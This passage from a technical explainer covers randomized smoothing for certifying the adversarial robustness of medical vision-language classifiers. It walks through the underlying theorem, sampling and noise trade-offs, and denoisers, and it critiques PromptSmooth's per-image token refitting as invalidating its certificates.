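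The bound assumes the worst case, in which an attacker designs the classifier but must still label 98.65% of the cloud around x as "tumour". The attacker wants as little as possible of the cloud around x + δ to get that label. The best strategy is to rank all possible noisy images by how much more likely they are in the second cloud than in the first, then label images "tumour" from the bottom of the ranking up until they make up 98.65% of the first cloud.

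This applies the Neyman–Pearson lemma, a 1933 result about statistical tests. The lemma shows that the best way to decide which of two distributions produced a sample is to compare the same likelihood ratio with a threshold.

For two Gaussian clouds with the same σ, the ratio depends only on how far a noisy image lies in the direction of the perturbation δ, and it increases with that distance. The worst possible classifier therefore has one flat boundary perpendicular to δ, with "tumour" on the side away from the attack. The region on one side of such a boundary is called a half-space.

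Moving the cloud towards this boundary reduces the share of "tumour" votes to

Φ(Φ⁻¹(pA) − ‖δ‖/σ)

For the tissue patch, the share is still at least 84% after a perturbation of size 0.3, and at least 58% after one of size 0.5. At about 0.55 it could be as low as 50%, so the certificate ends there.

The threshold can differ from one half. *Certified Robustness under Heterogeneous Perturbations via Hybrid Randomized Smoothing* (Delattre, Wu and colleagues, 2026) certifies filters that flag unsafe content when the share of "unsafe" votes exceeds a small threshold τ. The radius is then σ(Φ⁻¹(pA) − Φ⁻¹(τ)). If a pathology system flagged any patch with more than 10% "tumour" votes, the radius of the example patch would rise from 0.55 to about 0.87. But "no tumour" would become harder to certify, because the share of "tumour" votes would have to stay below 10%.

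Cohen and colleagues also proved that no formula can certify a larger radius from the bounds on the votes alone. For any perturbation δ larger than R, some classifier fits the same bounds around x but gives a different answer at x + δ. A real network may behave much better than this worst case. Cohen and colleagues construct an example in which the smoothed classifier gives the same label everywhere, yet the certified radius is close to zero. A small certified radius therefore doesn't show that a successful attack exists just outside it.

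### How sampling limits the radius

Even a unanimous vote cannot prove that the true probability is 100%. If all n noisy copies receive the same label, the lower bound on that probability is α^(1/n), which approaches 1 slowly as n grows. The table shows the largest radius that a unanimous vote can certify at α = 0.001.

| Noisy copies | Lower bound pA | Largest radius | Largest radius at σ = 0.25 |
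|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.933 | 1.5σ | 0.38 |
| 1,000 | 0.9931 | 2.5σ | 0.62 |
| 10,000 | 0.99931 | 3.2σ | 0.80 |
| 100,000 | 0.999931 | 3.8σ | 0.95 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.9999931 | 4.3σ | 1.09 |

Going from 10,000 to 100,000 noisy copies takes ten times as much computation but raises the maximum certifiable radius by less than a fifth. Even for the program that always answers "normal", 100,000 copies would certify a radius of only 3.8σ.

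Certification is slow for the same reason. Cohen and colleagues needed 110 seconds to certify each ImageNet photograph with 100,000 copies on a graphics card of the time. Predicting a label without a radius takes far fewer copies. With 100 copies, prediction took 0.15 seconds, but the smoothed classifier abstained on 12% of images. It abstained on 4% with 1,000 copies and 1% with 10,000.

Attackers can exploit abstention. A perturbation slightly smaller than the certified radius can bring the vote close to a tie, so that the system often abstains and the clinician gets no result. The guarantee still holds, because the smoothed classifier's true majority label has not changed.

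Image-text classifiers can save time when a user rewords the labels, because the embeddings of the noisy images stay the same. Nirala and colleagues store these embeddings and only recompute their similarity to the new sentences, which made certifying a new set of labels 46 times faster for one version of CLIP on ImageNet. Replacing the stored embeddings with draws from a fitted normal distribution raised the speedup to 137 times, but the resulting radii are no longer proven and are sometimes slightly larger than the properly certified ones.

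### Choosing the noise level

The radius is proportional to σ, so it is tempting to add more noise. However, noise also hides the details that the model needs. Voráček and Hein (2022), in *Sound Randomized Smoothing in Floating-Point Arithmetic*, certified 500 CIFAR-10 images with networks built for four noise levels:

| σ | Certified accuracy at radius 0 | At 0.25 | At 0.5 | At 1.0 | At 1.5 | At 2.0 |
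|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.12 | 87.8% | 77.8% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| 0.25 | 83.6% | 74.6% | 60.0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| 0.5 | 70.8% | 61.8% | 50.2% | 33.8% | 17.4% | 0% |
| 1.0 | 51.2% | 44.8% | 38.0% | 27.8% | 18.2% | 11.2% |

The zeros occur because the number of samples limits the radius that can be certified. At σ = 0.12, for example, 100,000 samples cannot certify a radius above about 0.46. Raising the noise from the lowest level to the highest allows a radius of 2.0 to be certified for about one image in nine, but more than a third of the images no longer get a correct answer.

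Headline results often give the best certified accuracy at each radius across several noise levels. In this table, those would be 77.8% at radius 0.25 and 33.8% at radius 1.0, but the two figures come from different classifiers. A hospital that installs one classifier would get only the accuracies in that classifier's row.

Larger images tolerate more noise. Averaging each block of 16 pixels shrinks a 224 by 224 image to 56 by 56 and reduces independent noise to a quarter of its original strength. Cohen and colleagues conclude that high-resolution images allow a larger σ, and therefore a larger radius, before the noise destroys the content that distinguishes the classes.

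The best σ varies between images, so it would help to choose it for each one. But that can break the proof, because an attacker's perturbation might also change the chosen σ. Sun, Mao and Vechev (2025) proved in *Dual Randomized Smoothing* that the guarantee still holds if σ is constant throughout the certified region. They use one smoothed model to choose σ and certify that choice, and another to classify the image. The final radius is the smaller of the two models' radii.

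This takes about 60% more computation. On CIFAR-10, it improved certified accuracy over earlier methods with adjustable noise by 15.6% at radius 0.5, 20.0% at 0.75 and 15.7% at 1.0. These are relative gains, so the increases in percentage points are smaller.

### Making the model accurate under noise

Models trained only on clean images usually fail on very noisy ones. Salman, Sun and colleagues (2020), in *Denoised Smoothing*, applied smoothing to an ordinary ImageNet classifier and certified only 4% of images at radius 0.5. *Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness* (2026) describes the same sharp loss of certified accuracy when models are trained without noise. The proof is still valid for such a model, but few images can be certified because the votes are split among labels or favour the wrong one.

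Cohen and colleagues solved this by training the base classifier on images with the same level of noise. Their certified accuracy on ImageNet was 49% at radius 0.5. Each noise level needs its own training run. For a Med-VLM, retraining also requires large collections of images and reports, which many hospitals don't have and which are hard to share because they contain patient data.

Salman and colleagues instead put a denoiser, a network that removes noise, in front of an unchanged classifier. They trained a separate denoiser for each noise level. One training goal was to reproduce the clean image as closely as possible. Another was to preserve the label the classifier gives the clean image, and this worked better on CIFAR-10.

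The denoiser raised certified accuracy at radius 0.5 from 4% to 33%. A denoiser trained on stand-in models, without access to the classifier's weights, still reached 31%. The researchers also applied the method to commercial image-classification services from Microsoft, Google, Amazon and Clarifai, so a hospital could in principle smooth a model it can only query.

Carlini, Tramèr and colleagues (2022), in *(Certified!!) Adversarial Robustness for Free!*, used an existing diffusion model and an existing classifier, with no further training. A diffusion model learns to generate images by removing Gaussian noise step by step. Each step corresponds to a particular amount of noise, so the same model works for every σ. They found the step that matched σ, rescaled the noisy image, ran the diffusion model once and labelled the result with the classifier.

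Running the denoiser once was also more accurate than running it through all the remaining steps. Carlini and colleagues suggest that repeated steps add fresh noise and destroy information about the original image, which the denoiser then replaces with generated detail. *Robustifying Diffusion-Denoised Smoothing Against Covariate Shift* (2025) also warns that errors accumulate over multiple steps.

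Carlini and colleagues compared the three remedies on ImageNet. The table gives the best result at each radius across several noise levels, and the clean accuracy of the model with the best result at radius 0.5.

| Remedy | Clean accuracy | Certified accuracy at radius 0.5 | At 1.0 | At 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retraining on noisy images | 67.0% | 49.0% | 37.0% | 29.0% |
| Trained denoiser | 60.0% | 33.0% | 14.0% | 6.0% |
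| Diffusion model as denoiser | 82.8% | 71.1% | 54.3% | 38.1% |

Only part of the gain came from the diffusion model, because Carlini and colleagues also used a much stronger classifier and models trained on extra data. Their advantage disappeared at large radii. At radius 3.0, they certified 13.1% of images, compared with 23.4% for the best classifier trained for smoothing. *DiffSmooth* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2023) later combined diffusion denoising with classifiers trained for smoothing and raised certified accuracy at radius 1.5 to 53.0%.

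All these results are for everyday photographs. A diffusion model for medical scans needs large amounts of medical training data, so this remedy takes more work to apply in a hospital.

### Which model the certificate covers

The certificate applies to the smoothed classifier, which includes the noise, any denoiser and the vote. Salman and colleagues state that their method makes this new classifier robust, not the original. If a clinic certifies a model in testing but then runs the original once per scan to save time, those answers have no guarantee.

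The smoothed classifier can also disagree with the original on clean images. The classifier that Carlini and colleagues used was 88.6% accurate on its own, but with smoothing its accuracy fell to 82.8% at the lowest noise level and 60.0% at the highest. A hospital therefore has to validate the smoothed system's diagnostic accuracy separately. For instance, a denoiser could remove a small lung nodule along with the noise, and the smoothed classifier might then output "normal" with a large certified radius.

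A certificate is still useful if the scan was altered before it reached the hospital. Suppose the received scan has a certified radius of 0.55 and an attacker changed the original by less than that. The original then lies within the certified region, so the smoothed classifier would have given it the same label.

### What must hold for the proof

The base classifier must stay fixed. Voráček and Hein give the extreme example of a program that answers 0 to its first million queries and 1 to all later ones. If certification used only those first million queries, it would record only zeros and report a large radius, even though every later answer would be 1. Less obviously, a system that adapts its weights or prompt to each incoming image uses a different base classifier for each one, so the votes around x provide no guarantee about the classifier that would handle x + δ. The hospital also has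 to certify the model again after a software update.

Randomized smoothing must count every noisy copy, including those on which the model is unsure. Khilji, Furutanpey and Dustdar (2026) show in *The Geometry of Randomized Smoothing on Feasible Sets* that discarding the unsure copies can invalidate the radius. If a system discards nine of every ten copies and 90% of the rest agree on a label, only 9% of all copies support that label. The theorem applies to that 9%, and the share of copies discarded can change when the image changes.

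In one of their examples, a filter keeps only copies on which the model is more than 90% confident. Using the predicted label's share of the remaining copies gives a radius of 0.19, but the label changes at a distance of 0.10. Dividing by all copies, including the discarded ones, correctly gives a radius of exactly 0.10. Applying the same processing to every copy, as a denoiser does, doesn't cause this problem.

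The guarantee requires the noise to be independent and follow the stated distribution. Dahiya, Shumailov and Anderson (2023), in *Machine Learning needs Better Randomness Standards*, tampered with a random-number generator by changing one bit in every 64. This made robustness estimates wrong by a factor of up to 81, yet the generator passed the tests suggested by NIST, the US standards agency. An attacker would need access to the software that generates the noise, so the risk comes mainly from compromised suppliers or insiders.

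The stated error rate α must also match the procedure used to certify the images. At α = 0.001, up to 100 of 100,000 certificates may be wrong on average. The actual number may be lower, since a network can remain stable even when the estimated bound is too high. But if a vendor certifies each image ten times and reports only the largest radius, the chance of error for each image can rise to almost 1%.

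A stricter error rate reduces the certified radius only slightly. To have at least a 99.9% chance that all 100,000 certificates are valid, a hospital could set α to 0.00000001. The example patch's radius would then fall from 0.55 to about 0.53.

Finally, the guarantee can fail in practice because the theorem assumes exact numbers, while computers round them. In *Getting a-Round Guarantees*, Jin, Ohrimenko and Rubinstein (2022) exploited rounding errors to find perturbations that changed the label inside a certified radius. They attacked linear classifiers and a small network, all certified by methods other than randomized smoothing, and succeeded on up to 15% of images for the network. Subtracting a small safety margin does not reliably fix this, because the error depends on the model and the data. They recommend interval arithmetic, which tracks the range of values that rounding could produce.

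Voráček and Hein showed that smoothing has its own version of this problem. They built a single-pixel classifier that subtracts 210/255 from the input, adds it back and checks whether the result exactly equals the input. With exact arithmetic, it always would. On a computer, rounding leaves traces of the original pixel value in the last digits of the noisy value. Nearly all noisy copies of a pixel at 210/255 passed the check, compared with 46% of noisy copies of a black pixel.

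Smoothing certified a radius of 1.26 around a pixel value of 210/255, even though a black pixel, only 0.82 away, has a different label. The researchers extended the method to whole images and built a classifier with 100% certified accuracy at radius 3 on 1,000 CIFAR-10 images, although every image had an adversarial example within a distance of 1.

The proposed remedy is to draw the noisy pixel values directly from a grid of whole numbers, which avoids uncontrolled rounding. This increased certification time per CIFAR-10 image only from 9.82 to 9.87 seconds. Certified accuracies hardly changed for ordinary classifiers, so rounding probably hasn't distorted published results much. The danger is that a vendor could design a model to exploit rounding errors and pass certification, much as carmakers designed diesel engines to detect emissions tests.

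Certificates from other methods can also fail when a model moves to different hardware. In *No Soundness in the Real World*, Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025) built networks whose behavior depends on the order and precision of a computer's calculations, and these networks misled every verifier tested. An auditor should therefore test the software and hardware the clinic will use.

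## How well have medical image-text classifiers been certified?

Image-text classifiers trained on clean scans do badly on very noisy ones, so randomized smoothing can certify little until the classifiers are adapted. *PromptSmooth* (Hussein, Shamshad and colleagues, 2024) adapts three medical classifiers by training a few input tokens and leaving the models' weights unchanged. On colon tissue, it reports that 81.0% of test images were both correctly classified and certified at an L2 radius of 0.25. However, much of the improvement comes from a step that violates a condition of the proof, and most of the chest X-ray results are no better than always giving the same answer.

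### How PromptSmooth works

The text encoder splits each label sentence, such as "An H&E image patch of Tumor", into tokens and represents each token as a list of numbers. Prompt learning replaces the tokens before the label with learned tokens, whose numbers are adjusted during training and need not correspond to real words. PromptSmooth uses five learned tokens and leaves both encoders unchanged.

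The few-shot variant trains the tokens before anyone uses the system, with 16 labelled images per class. It adds Gaussian noise to the images and adjusts the tokens to make the correct labels more probable. For nine types of colon tissue, this means 144 labelled images and about 40 seconds of training. The training noise covers a range of strengths, so a single set of tokens serves every noise level. This probably lowers certified accuracy somewhat, because Cohen and colleagues found that classifiers do best when the training noise matches the noise used in the vote.

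The zero-shot variant needs no labelled images. It refits the tokens to each test image, using 100 noisy copies. The system averages the model's label probabilities over these copies and computes the entropy of the average:

H = −Σ p̄ᵢ log p̄ᵢ

Here p̄ᵢ is the average probability of the i-th label. Entropy is zero when one label has all the probability and highest when the labels share it equally. For example, average probabilities of 60%, 25% and 15% give an entropy of 0.94 with natural logarithms, while 90%, 7% and 3% give 0.39. The system takes one gradient step that lowers the entropy, then certifies the image with 10,000 noisy copies. Because the step does not use the true label, it tends to strengthen whichever label is already ahead, even if that label is wrong.

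The full method combines the two variants. It starts with the few-shot tokens and refits them to each test image.

### Results on colon tissue

Hussein and colleagues tested PLIP and Quilt, both trained on pathology images with text, and MedCLIP, trained on chest X-rays. They used 500 test images from each of four pathology datasets and two X-ray datasets. The images measured 224 by 224 pixels. The noise levels were σ = 0.1, 0.25, 0.5 and 1.0, and the error rate α was 0.001.

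The main results are for PLIP on KatherColon, a set of colon tissue patches in nine classes:

| Method | Certified accuracy at radius 0.25 | At 0.75 | At 1.5 | Refits tokens to each image? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hand-written prompts | 38.2% | 17.6% | 11.0% | No |
| Tokens trained on clean images | 56.0% | 14.2% | 11.0% | No |
| Trained denoiser | 39.2% | 25.6% | 14.6% | No |
| Diffusion model as denoiser | 49.0% | 34.0% | 16.0% | No |
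| PromptSmooth, few-shot only | 67.6% | 35.6% | 17.6% | No |
| PromptSmooth, zero-shot only | 49.0% | 29.0% | 27.4% | Yes |
| PromptSmooth, both | 81.0% | 73.2% | 45.6% | Yes |

PromptSmooth also certified images faster, taking 1.9 seconds per image, compared with 17 seconds for the trained denoiser and 4 minutes 40 seconds for the diffusion model. At those rates, 10,000 tissue patches would take about 5 hours, 2 days and 32 days, respectively. The denoiser also needed almost nine hours of one-time training.

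The comparison probably favours PromptSmooth. When a reviewer questioned its fairness, Hussein and colleagues replied that they had applied the denoisers to the same medical models. But the denoiser methods apparently did not use the labelled examples. The highest clean accuracy was 55.0% with the trained denoiser and 58.0% with the diffusion model, close to the 56.6% that PLIP achieved with hand-written prompts, whereas few-shot training raised PLIP's accuracy to 81.2%. A fairer test would have combined the trained tokens with a denoiser.

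The diffusion results are also all whole percentages, whereas the other results come in steps of 0.2 points, as expected with 500 images. Perhaps the slow diffusion method was run on only 100 images. If so, its 16.0% at radius 1.5 has a margin of error of about 7 points.

### Different radii, different classifiers

For each radius, Hussein and colleagues report the best result across the four noise levels. The clean accuracy printed beside each result shows where the classifier changes. With 10,000 noisy copies, a unanimous vote can certify a radius of at most 3.2σ, and the changes occur exactly where this limit would force a move to stronger noise. The full method's results on colon tissue therefore almost certainly come from three classifiers:

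| Likely σ | Clean accuracy | Reported certified accuracy | Largest possible radius |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 82.0% | 81.8% at radius 0.1, 81.0% at 0.25 | 0.32 |
| 0.25 | 76.6% | 74.8% at radius 0.5, 73.2% at 0.75 | 0.80 |
| 0.5 | 54.0% | 48.4% at radius 1.0, 47.2% at 1.25, 45.6% at 1.5 | 1.60 |

A laboratory would have to choose one of these classifiers. The first is the most accurate but can't certify anything beyond a radius of 0.32. The third can certify a radius of 1.5 but doesn't give the correct answer for almost half of the unaltered patches.

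Reporting only the best result can favour a useless classifier. On SkinCancer, which has 16 classes, the few-shot variant certified 9.0% of images at radius 1.0 and had a clean accuracy of 36.6%. At radius 1.25, certified and clean accuracy are both reported as 6.2%. One in sixteen is 6.25%, so this classifier almost certainly gave every image the same label. It had the best certified accuracy at that radius because its answer never changed, even though the classifier reported at radius 1.0 was almost six times as accurate on clean images.

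### Chest X-rays compared with a constant answer

Under strong noise, several classifiers scored the same at every radius: 11.0% with nine classes, 25.0% with four and 50.0% with two. A program that always gives the same label would get almost exactly these scores on balanced test sets, and the results suggest that the test sets were balanced. For the X-rays, this baseline would score about 50% on the two-class COVID set and 33% on the three-class RSNA Pneumonia set.

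| Radius | COVID, PromptSmooth | COVID, diffusion model | COVID, constant answer | RSNA, PromptSmooth | RSNA, diffusion model | RSNA, constant answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 69.0% | 37.0% | 50% | 40.8% | 40.0% | 33% |
| 0.25 | 68.4% | 22.0% | 50% | 35.8% | 28.0% | 33% |
| 0.5 | 52.8% | 6.0% | 50% | 33.4% | 12.0% | 33% |
| 0.75 | 52.6% | 1.0% | 50% | 32.0% | 1.0% | 33% |

With 500 images, the margin of error is about 4 points. PromptSmooth clearly beats a constant answer at radii 0.1 and 0.25 on the COVID set, but only at 0.1 on the RSNA set. At radius 0.75 on the RSNA set, it scored 32.0%, slightly less than a constant answer would have, though far more than the diffusion model's 1.0%. Clean accuracy at that noise level was only 34.6%, so the classifier had almost no diagnostic ability left to certify.

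Certified accuracy for each class would show whether these classifiers had collapsed completely, giving every image the same label. A collapsed classifier scores 100% in one class and zero in the others, while a weak but working one would have some correct, certified predictions in every class.

When Hussein and colleagues released their code in August 2024, it covered only PLIP. The code for Quilt and MedCLIP was still to come, so outsiders could not easily check the X-ray results.

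### Why refitting breaks the proof

The smoothing theorem requires a fixed base classifier. The zero-shot variant and the full method refit their tokens for each image, so an altered image gets a different classifier from the original and the theorem does not apply. The few-shot variant uses the same tokens for every image, so its certificates are valid.

An extreme example shows how the guarantee can fail. Suppose refitting is so strong that every noisy copy gets the label that led the vote before refitting. Two tissue patches are an L2 distance of 0.2 apart. Before refitting, "tumour" leads on the first patch with 51% of the votes, and "normal" leads on the second with 51%. After refitting, both votes are unanimous, and at σ = 0.25 each patch receives a certified radius of 0.80. The patches lie within that radius of each other but have different labels, so both certificates are false.

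PromptSmooth's single gradient step is weaker than this, but it has a similar effect on the votes. At σ = 0.25, certifying a radius of 0.75 requires at least 9,997 of the 10,000 noisy copies to agree. On colon tissue, the few-shot tokens classified 75.6% of images correctly and certified 35.6% at that radius, so fewer than half of the correct answers had that level of agreement. Refitting raised clean accuracy by only one percentage point, to 76.6%, but raised certified accuracy to 73.2%, so almost all the correct answers then had it.

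The same happened on PanNuke, a two-class pathology set, where the full method certified every correctly classified image at every reported radius. In a separate test of the zero-shot variant, certified accuracy kept rising with more gradient steps, up to eight. This would be expected if refitting itself creates the agreement.

The refitted system may still be stable in practice. Testing this would require searching within the claimed radius for an altered image that gets a different label after the tokens are refitted to it. An attack that kept the original tokens would not reveal the problem, because the theorem holds for those tokens.

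The certificates might hold if the hospital fitted the tokens to the clean scan, stored them and used them for every later version of that scan. *Towards Strong Certified Defense with Universal Asymmetric Randomization* (2025), a paper on tailoring noise to individual images, likewise requires the same smoothed classifier for the original and altered images. Stored tokens would therefore protect a scan that someone alters after certification, but not one that arrives already altered, because the hospital would have no clean version to fit them to.

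Researchers had already encountered this problem with noise levels. *Data-Dependent Randomized Smoothing* (2020) used a separate noise level, σ, for each image to enlarge its certified radius. In *Intriguing Properties of Input-dependent Randomized Smoothing*, Súkeník, Kuvshinov and Günnemann (2021) examined four early papers of this kind and concluded that three claimed mathematically invalid results.

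They also calculated how much the noise can vary between images. Suppose 99.9% of the votes around a 256 by 256 pixel colour image agree. Those votes can't certify that a neighbouring image gets the same label if its σ is more than 0.6% lower, however close the two images are, because small differences add up over nearly 200,000 pixel values.

Neither PromptSmooth's published reviews nor the authors' reply discusses refitting. The reviewers asked about the types of attack, the choice of Gaussian noise and the method's relevance to clinics. Hussein and colleagues replied that, by Cohen and colleagues' theorem, the guarantee holds for any attack within the certified radius. This is true of the few-shot variant, but it does not answer the objection to refitting.

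### Possible repairs

One way to restore the proof is to treat refitting as part of the random procedure. Lyu, Shaikh and colleagues (2024), in *Adaptive Randomized Smoothing*, developed a theorem for systems that look at several noisy copies in turn and let the earlier ones influence how they process the later ones. If the i-th copy has noise level σᵢ, the certified radius is

R = (Φ⁻¹(pA) − Φ⁻¹(pB)) / (2√(Σ 1/σᵢ²))

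With a single copy, this is the ordinary formula. PromptSmooth would need 101 copies for each vote, 100 to fit the tokens and one to classify. If all the copies have the same noise level, the square root is about ten times larger, so the radius is about ten times smaller. At σ = 0.25, the largest possible radius falls from 0.80 to 0.08.

Averaging 101 noisy copies shrinks the certified radius because it removes about nine tenths of the noise, leaving much less to hide the attacker's change. Making every copy ten times noisier would restore the radius, but PLIP's accuracy collapses at much lower noise levels.

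This repair would also be slow. Each of the 10,000 votes must come from a run of the whole procedure, with 100 new fitting copies and its own gradient step. The system would therefore process about a million noisy copies per image instead of about ten thousand.

Valid adaptation can still help when it uses fewer noisy copies of the image. Lyu and colleagues used one noisy copy to decide which parts of the image matter and a second, less noisy copy to classify them, which raised certified accuracy on ImageNet by up to 1.6 points. By comparison, refitting added 28 points to PromptSmooth's certified accuracy on colon tissue at radius 1.5, although the two experiments used different images and norms. *Adaptive Diffusion Denoised Smoothing* (2025) applies the same theory as Lyu and colleagues to a diffusion model that uses the image repeatedly while reconstructing it.

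Another approach is to certify the choice of tokens, as Sun and colleagues do with the choice of σ. A laboratory could prepare a few token sets, then use one smoothed classifier to choose a set and another to label the image. PromptSmooth's gradient step could not make this choice, because even a tiny change to the image changes the tokens slightly.

A system could also store the region around each certified image and reuse that image's settings within it. Súkeník and colleagues point out that the answers then depend on the order in which images arrive, which attackers could exploit. Restarting the system would erase the regions and void the earlier guarantees, so a hospital would have to preserve the regions for as long as it used the system.

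If refitting changed only a few votes, a simple correction might be enough. *Incremental Randomized Smoothing Certification* (2023) proves that if a modified classifier disagrees with the original on at most a fraction ζ of the noisy copies, the modified classifier's certified radius is at least σΦ⁻¹(pA − ζ). With pA = 98.65% of the votes, σ = 0.25 and ζ = 0.5%, the radius falls from 0.55 to 0.52.

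This correction is useful after a small software update, when the hospital can measure ζ. For PromptSmooth, the hospital would need a limit on ζ that holds for the tokens fitted to every possible altered image, and testing the received image alone cannot establish one. The correction can also only reduce the radius, so it could not justify the large gains from refitting.

### What fixed tokens can certify

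Without refitting, only the few-shot variant of PromptSmooth gives valid results. The table compares these results with a constant answer and with the full method's results.

| Dataset and model | Constant answer | Fixed tokens, radius 0.1 | Fixed tokens, radius 0.25 | Fixed tokens, radius 0.75 | With refitting, radius 0.75 (no valid proof) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| KatherColon, PLIP | 11% | 78.2% | 67.6% | 35.6% | 73.2% |
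| SkinCancer, PLIP | 6% | 58.0% | 44.6% | 15.0% | 46.0% |
| PanNuke, PLIP | 50% | 68.8% | 58.8% | 50.0% | 68.8% |
| SICAPv2 (prostate), PLIP | 25% | 40.0% | 26.6% | 10.8% | 35.0% |
| COVID, MedCLIP | 50% | 58.0% | 48.8% | 42.8% | 52.6% |
| RSNA Pneumonia, MedCLIP | 33% | 34.4% | 31.2% | 23.6% | 32.0% |

The evidence is strongest for colon and skin tissue, where fixed tokens certify far more images than a constant answer at small radii. On PanNuke, the advantage is about 9 points at radius 0.25 and disappears at 0.75. On the prostate set, it has almost disappeared by 0.25. For chest X-rays, fixed tokens are clearly better than a constant answer only on the COVID set at radius 0.1.

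Training the tokens on noisy images helps. On colon tissue, the few-shot variant beat the diffusion model by 18.6 points at radius 0.25 and 11.2 points at 0.5. At radii of 0.75 and above, the difference was less than 2 points, too small to be meaningful with so few images. The few-shot variant is also much quicker than a diffusion model, so it may be a good choice for a laboratory that needs only small radii.

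Some results on the smaller datasets need checking. For Quilt on SkinCancer, the few-shot variant's reported certified accuracy rises from 51.0% at radius 0.25 to 53.0% at radius 0.5. Certified accuracy cannot increase with radius, because any image certified at the larger radius is also certified at the smaller one.

### PromptSmooth++ and later work

Shamshad, Hussein and Nandakumar (2025) introduced PromptSmooth++, a successor to PromptSmooth, in *Parameter-Efficient Multimodal Adaptation for Certified Robustness of Medical Vision-Language Models*. They argue that PromptSmooth struggled under strong noise because it adapted only the text side of the model. This is plausible, since noise damages the image embedding and new text tokens can't restore information that the image encoder has lost.

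The new few-shot variant trains visual tokens together with the text tokens. If both stay fixed afterwards, the smoothing theorem applies as usual.

The new zero-shot variant adapts the image encoder to each test image with low-rank adapters (LoRA). LoRA leaves a layer's weight matrix W unchanged and adds the product of two much smaller matrices, B and A, to give W + BA. In a layer with 768 inputs and 768 outputs, W has 589,824 weights, while rank-4 adapters have 6,144. As in PromptSmooth, the system adjusts the adapters to lower the entropy of its predictions on noisy copies of the image. The base classifier still changes from image to image, so the ordinary theorem doesn't cover it.

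Shamshad and colleagues report significantly higher certified accuracy than existing methods across several models and datasets. Gains from the few-shot variant would be progress towards certifying medical classifiers at higher noise levels, but those from the zero-shot variant could not count as certified without one of the repairs above or a new proof.

Other recent methods avoid refitting. *SafeMed-R1* (2025) applies smoothing to a model that answers questions about medical images and stays fixed after training. *Feature-Space Adversarial Robustness Certification for Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026) adds a module that keeps an image encoder's embeddings stable under Gaussian noise, without retraining the model it protects. If a hospital trained such a module on medical images and then froze it, it would use the same base classifier for every scan.

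## Can written answers, and changes to text and image together, be certified?

Smoothing can certify part of what a written answer says, such as whether it reports a collapsed lung, but not its wording. *SafeMed-R1* defines a certificate for answers to questions about scans but reports no certified accuracy. A separate proof covers simultaneous changes to image and text, but its tests used internet memes and certified robustness to only about three added tokens on average.

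### Why free text needs categories

Smoothing counts votes for labels, but a generative model has no fixed list of labels. If every distinct report counted as its own label, a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens and reports of 100 tokens would give about 10⁵⁰⁰ labels. On almost every scan, no label would get more than half the votes, so the procedure would abstain.

Seferis and colleagues solve this by adding a second model that sorts each answer into a category. They keep the question fixed, add noise to the image many times, generate an answer for each noisy copy and count the answers in each category. The usual formula then gives a radius within which the winning category cannot change. This works even if the generative model picks its words partly at random, because the theorem depends only on the probability that a noisy copy ends up in each category.

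The categories can be "harmful" and "harmless", or the commands that a robot understands. For open questions, which have no preset categories, the second model compares each new answer with the earlier ones and groups those with the same meaning. An answer that matches no earlier one starts a new group. The system returns the first answer in the largest group.

Grouping answers in this way is risky for medical text. "Possible small nodule" might match both "small nodule" and "no definite nodule", even though those two do not match. Its group would then depend on which answer came first. The smoothing theorem requires a rule that labels each noisy copy without reference to the others, so a hospital should define the categories beforehand.

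### When the second model misreads an answer

Let q be the lower bound on the share of answers that the second model puts in the winning category, and let ε be its error rate. If there are two categories and errors are equally likely in both directions, Seferis and colleagues show that the true share is at least

p = (q − ε) / (1 − 2ε)

For q = 0.95 and ε = 0.02, p is about 0.969, and at σ = 0.25 the radius grows from 0.41 to 0.47. The radius grows because random errors pull any vote towards 50:50, so a lopsided count implies an even more lopsided true vote.

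Overestimating ε is therefore dangerous. The paper describes ε as a bound on the error rate, but the derivation uses the actual rate. If the hospital in this example cautiously entered 5% instead of 2%, the formula would give p = 1 and an unlimited radius. Skipping the correction and using q directly is safer, and the paper proves that this is valid for any error rate below 50%.

That proof still assumes that errors are equally common in both directions. A second model might read a fifth of all "absent" reports as "present" and never make the opposite mistake. If 60% of its verdicts were "present", the true share would be 50%. The correct radius would then be zero, but using q at σ = 0.25 would give 0.06.

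An average error rate can also be misleading. A second model that misreads 2% of reports overall might misread nearly every report on one scan if the generative model keeps describing that scan with the same ambiguous phrase.

A hospital can avoid estimating ε by treating the two models as a single classifier. The ordinary theorem then guarantees that the second model's verdict will not change. It does not guarantee that the verdict matches the report, but the hospital can test that on ordinary reports.

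### What a certified finding leaves unprotected

A radiology report covers many findings, so a natural choice is to label each finding separately as "present", "absent", "uncertain" or "not mentioned". The last category matters because a report that does not mention a pneumothorax (air between the lung and the chest wall) has not ruled one out.

A certified "pneumothorax present" says nothing about its side or size, how urgent it is or what to do next. An attacker could change "small left pneumothorax, repeat X-ray tomorrow" to "large right pneumothorax, insert a chest drain" without affecting the certificate. Finer categories would protect these details, but they split the vote. The following invented example uses σ = 0.25 and ignores sampling error:

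| Category | Share of noisy reports | Certified radius |
|---|---|---|
| Pneumothorax present | 97% | 0.47 |
| Pneumothorax present, on the left | 80% | 0.21 |
| Small pneumothorax present, on the left | 55% | 0.03 |

The hospital can use the same noisy reports to certify every finding, so 14 findings don't require 14 times as many reports. It only has to divide the permitted error rate, α, among the findings. With 10,000 reports and an overall α of 0.001, this lowers the largest possible radius from 3.2σ to 3.1σ. All the findings are stable together up to the smallest of their radii.

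However, the winning findings may not match any single report. If a third of the reports mention an effusion and a nodule, a third an effusion and a fracture, and a third a nodule and a fracture, each finding gets two thirds of the votes, but no report mentions all three. A hospital that wants certified output should therefore display the list of findings. If it displays one of the generated reports instead, the software must at least check that the report agrees with the list, and the report's other details would still have no guarantee.

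### SafeMed-R1: strong results against one attack

Questions with a short answer avoid most of these problems. *SafeMed-R1* uses 88,995 image-question pairs from OmniMedVQA, a benchmark built from 73 public medical datasets. The pairs cover eight types of image, including CT, MRI, X-ray and ultrasound. The researchers trained on 71,333 pairs and tested on the other 17,662.

They trained two versions of Qwen3-VL-4B, a general-purpose model with four billion parameters. One answers directly, and the other writes out its reasoning first. Both learned to imitate correct answers. The reasoning version was then trained with reinforcement learning. It writes several responses to each question, a separate reward model scores their reasoning, and training makes the responses with above-average scores more likely. The reward does not depend on whether the final answer is correct.

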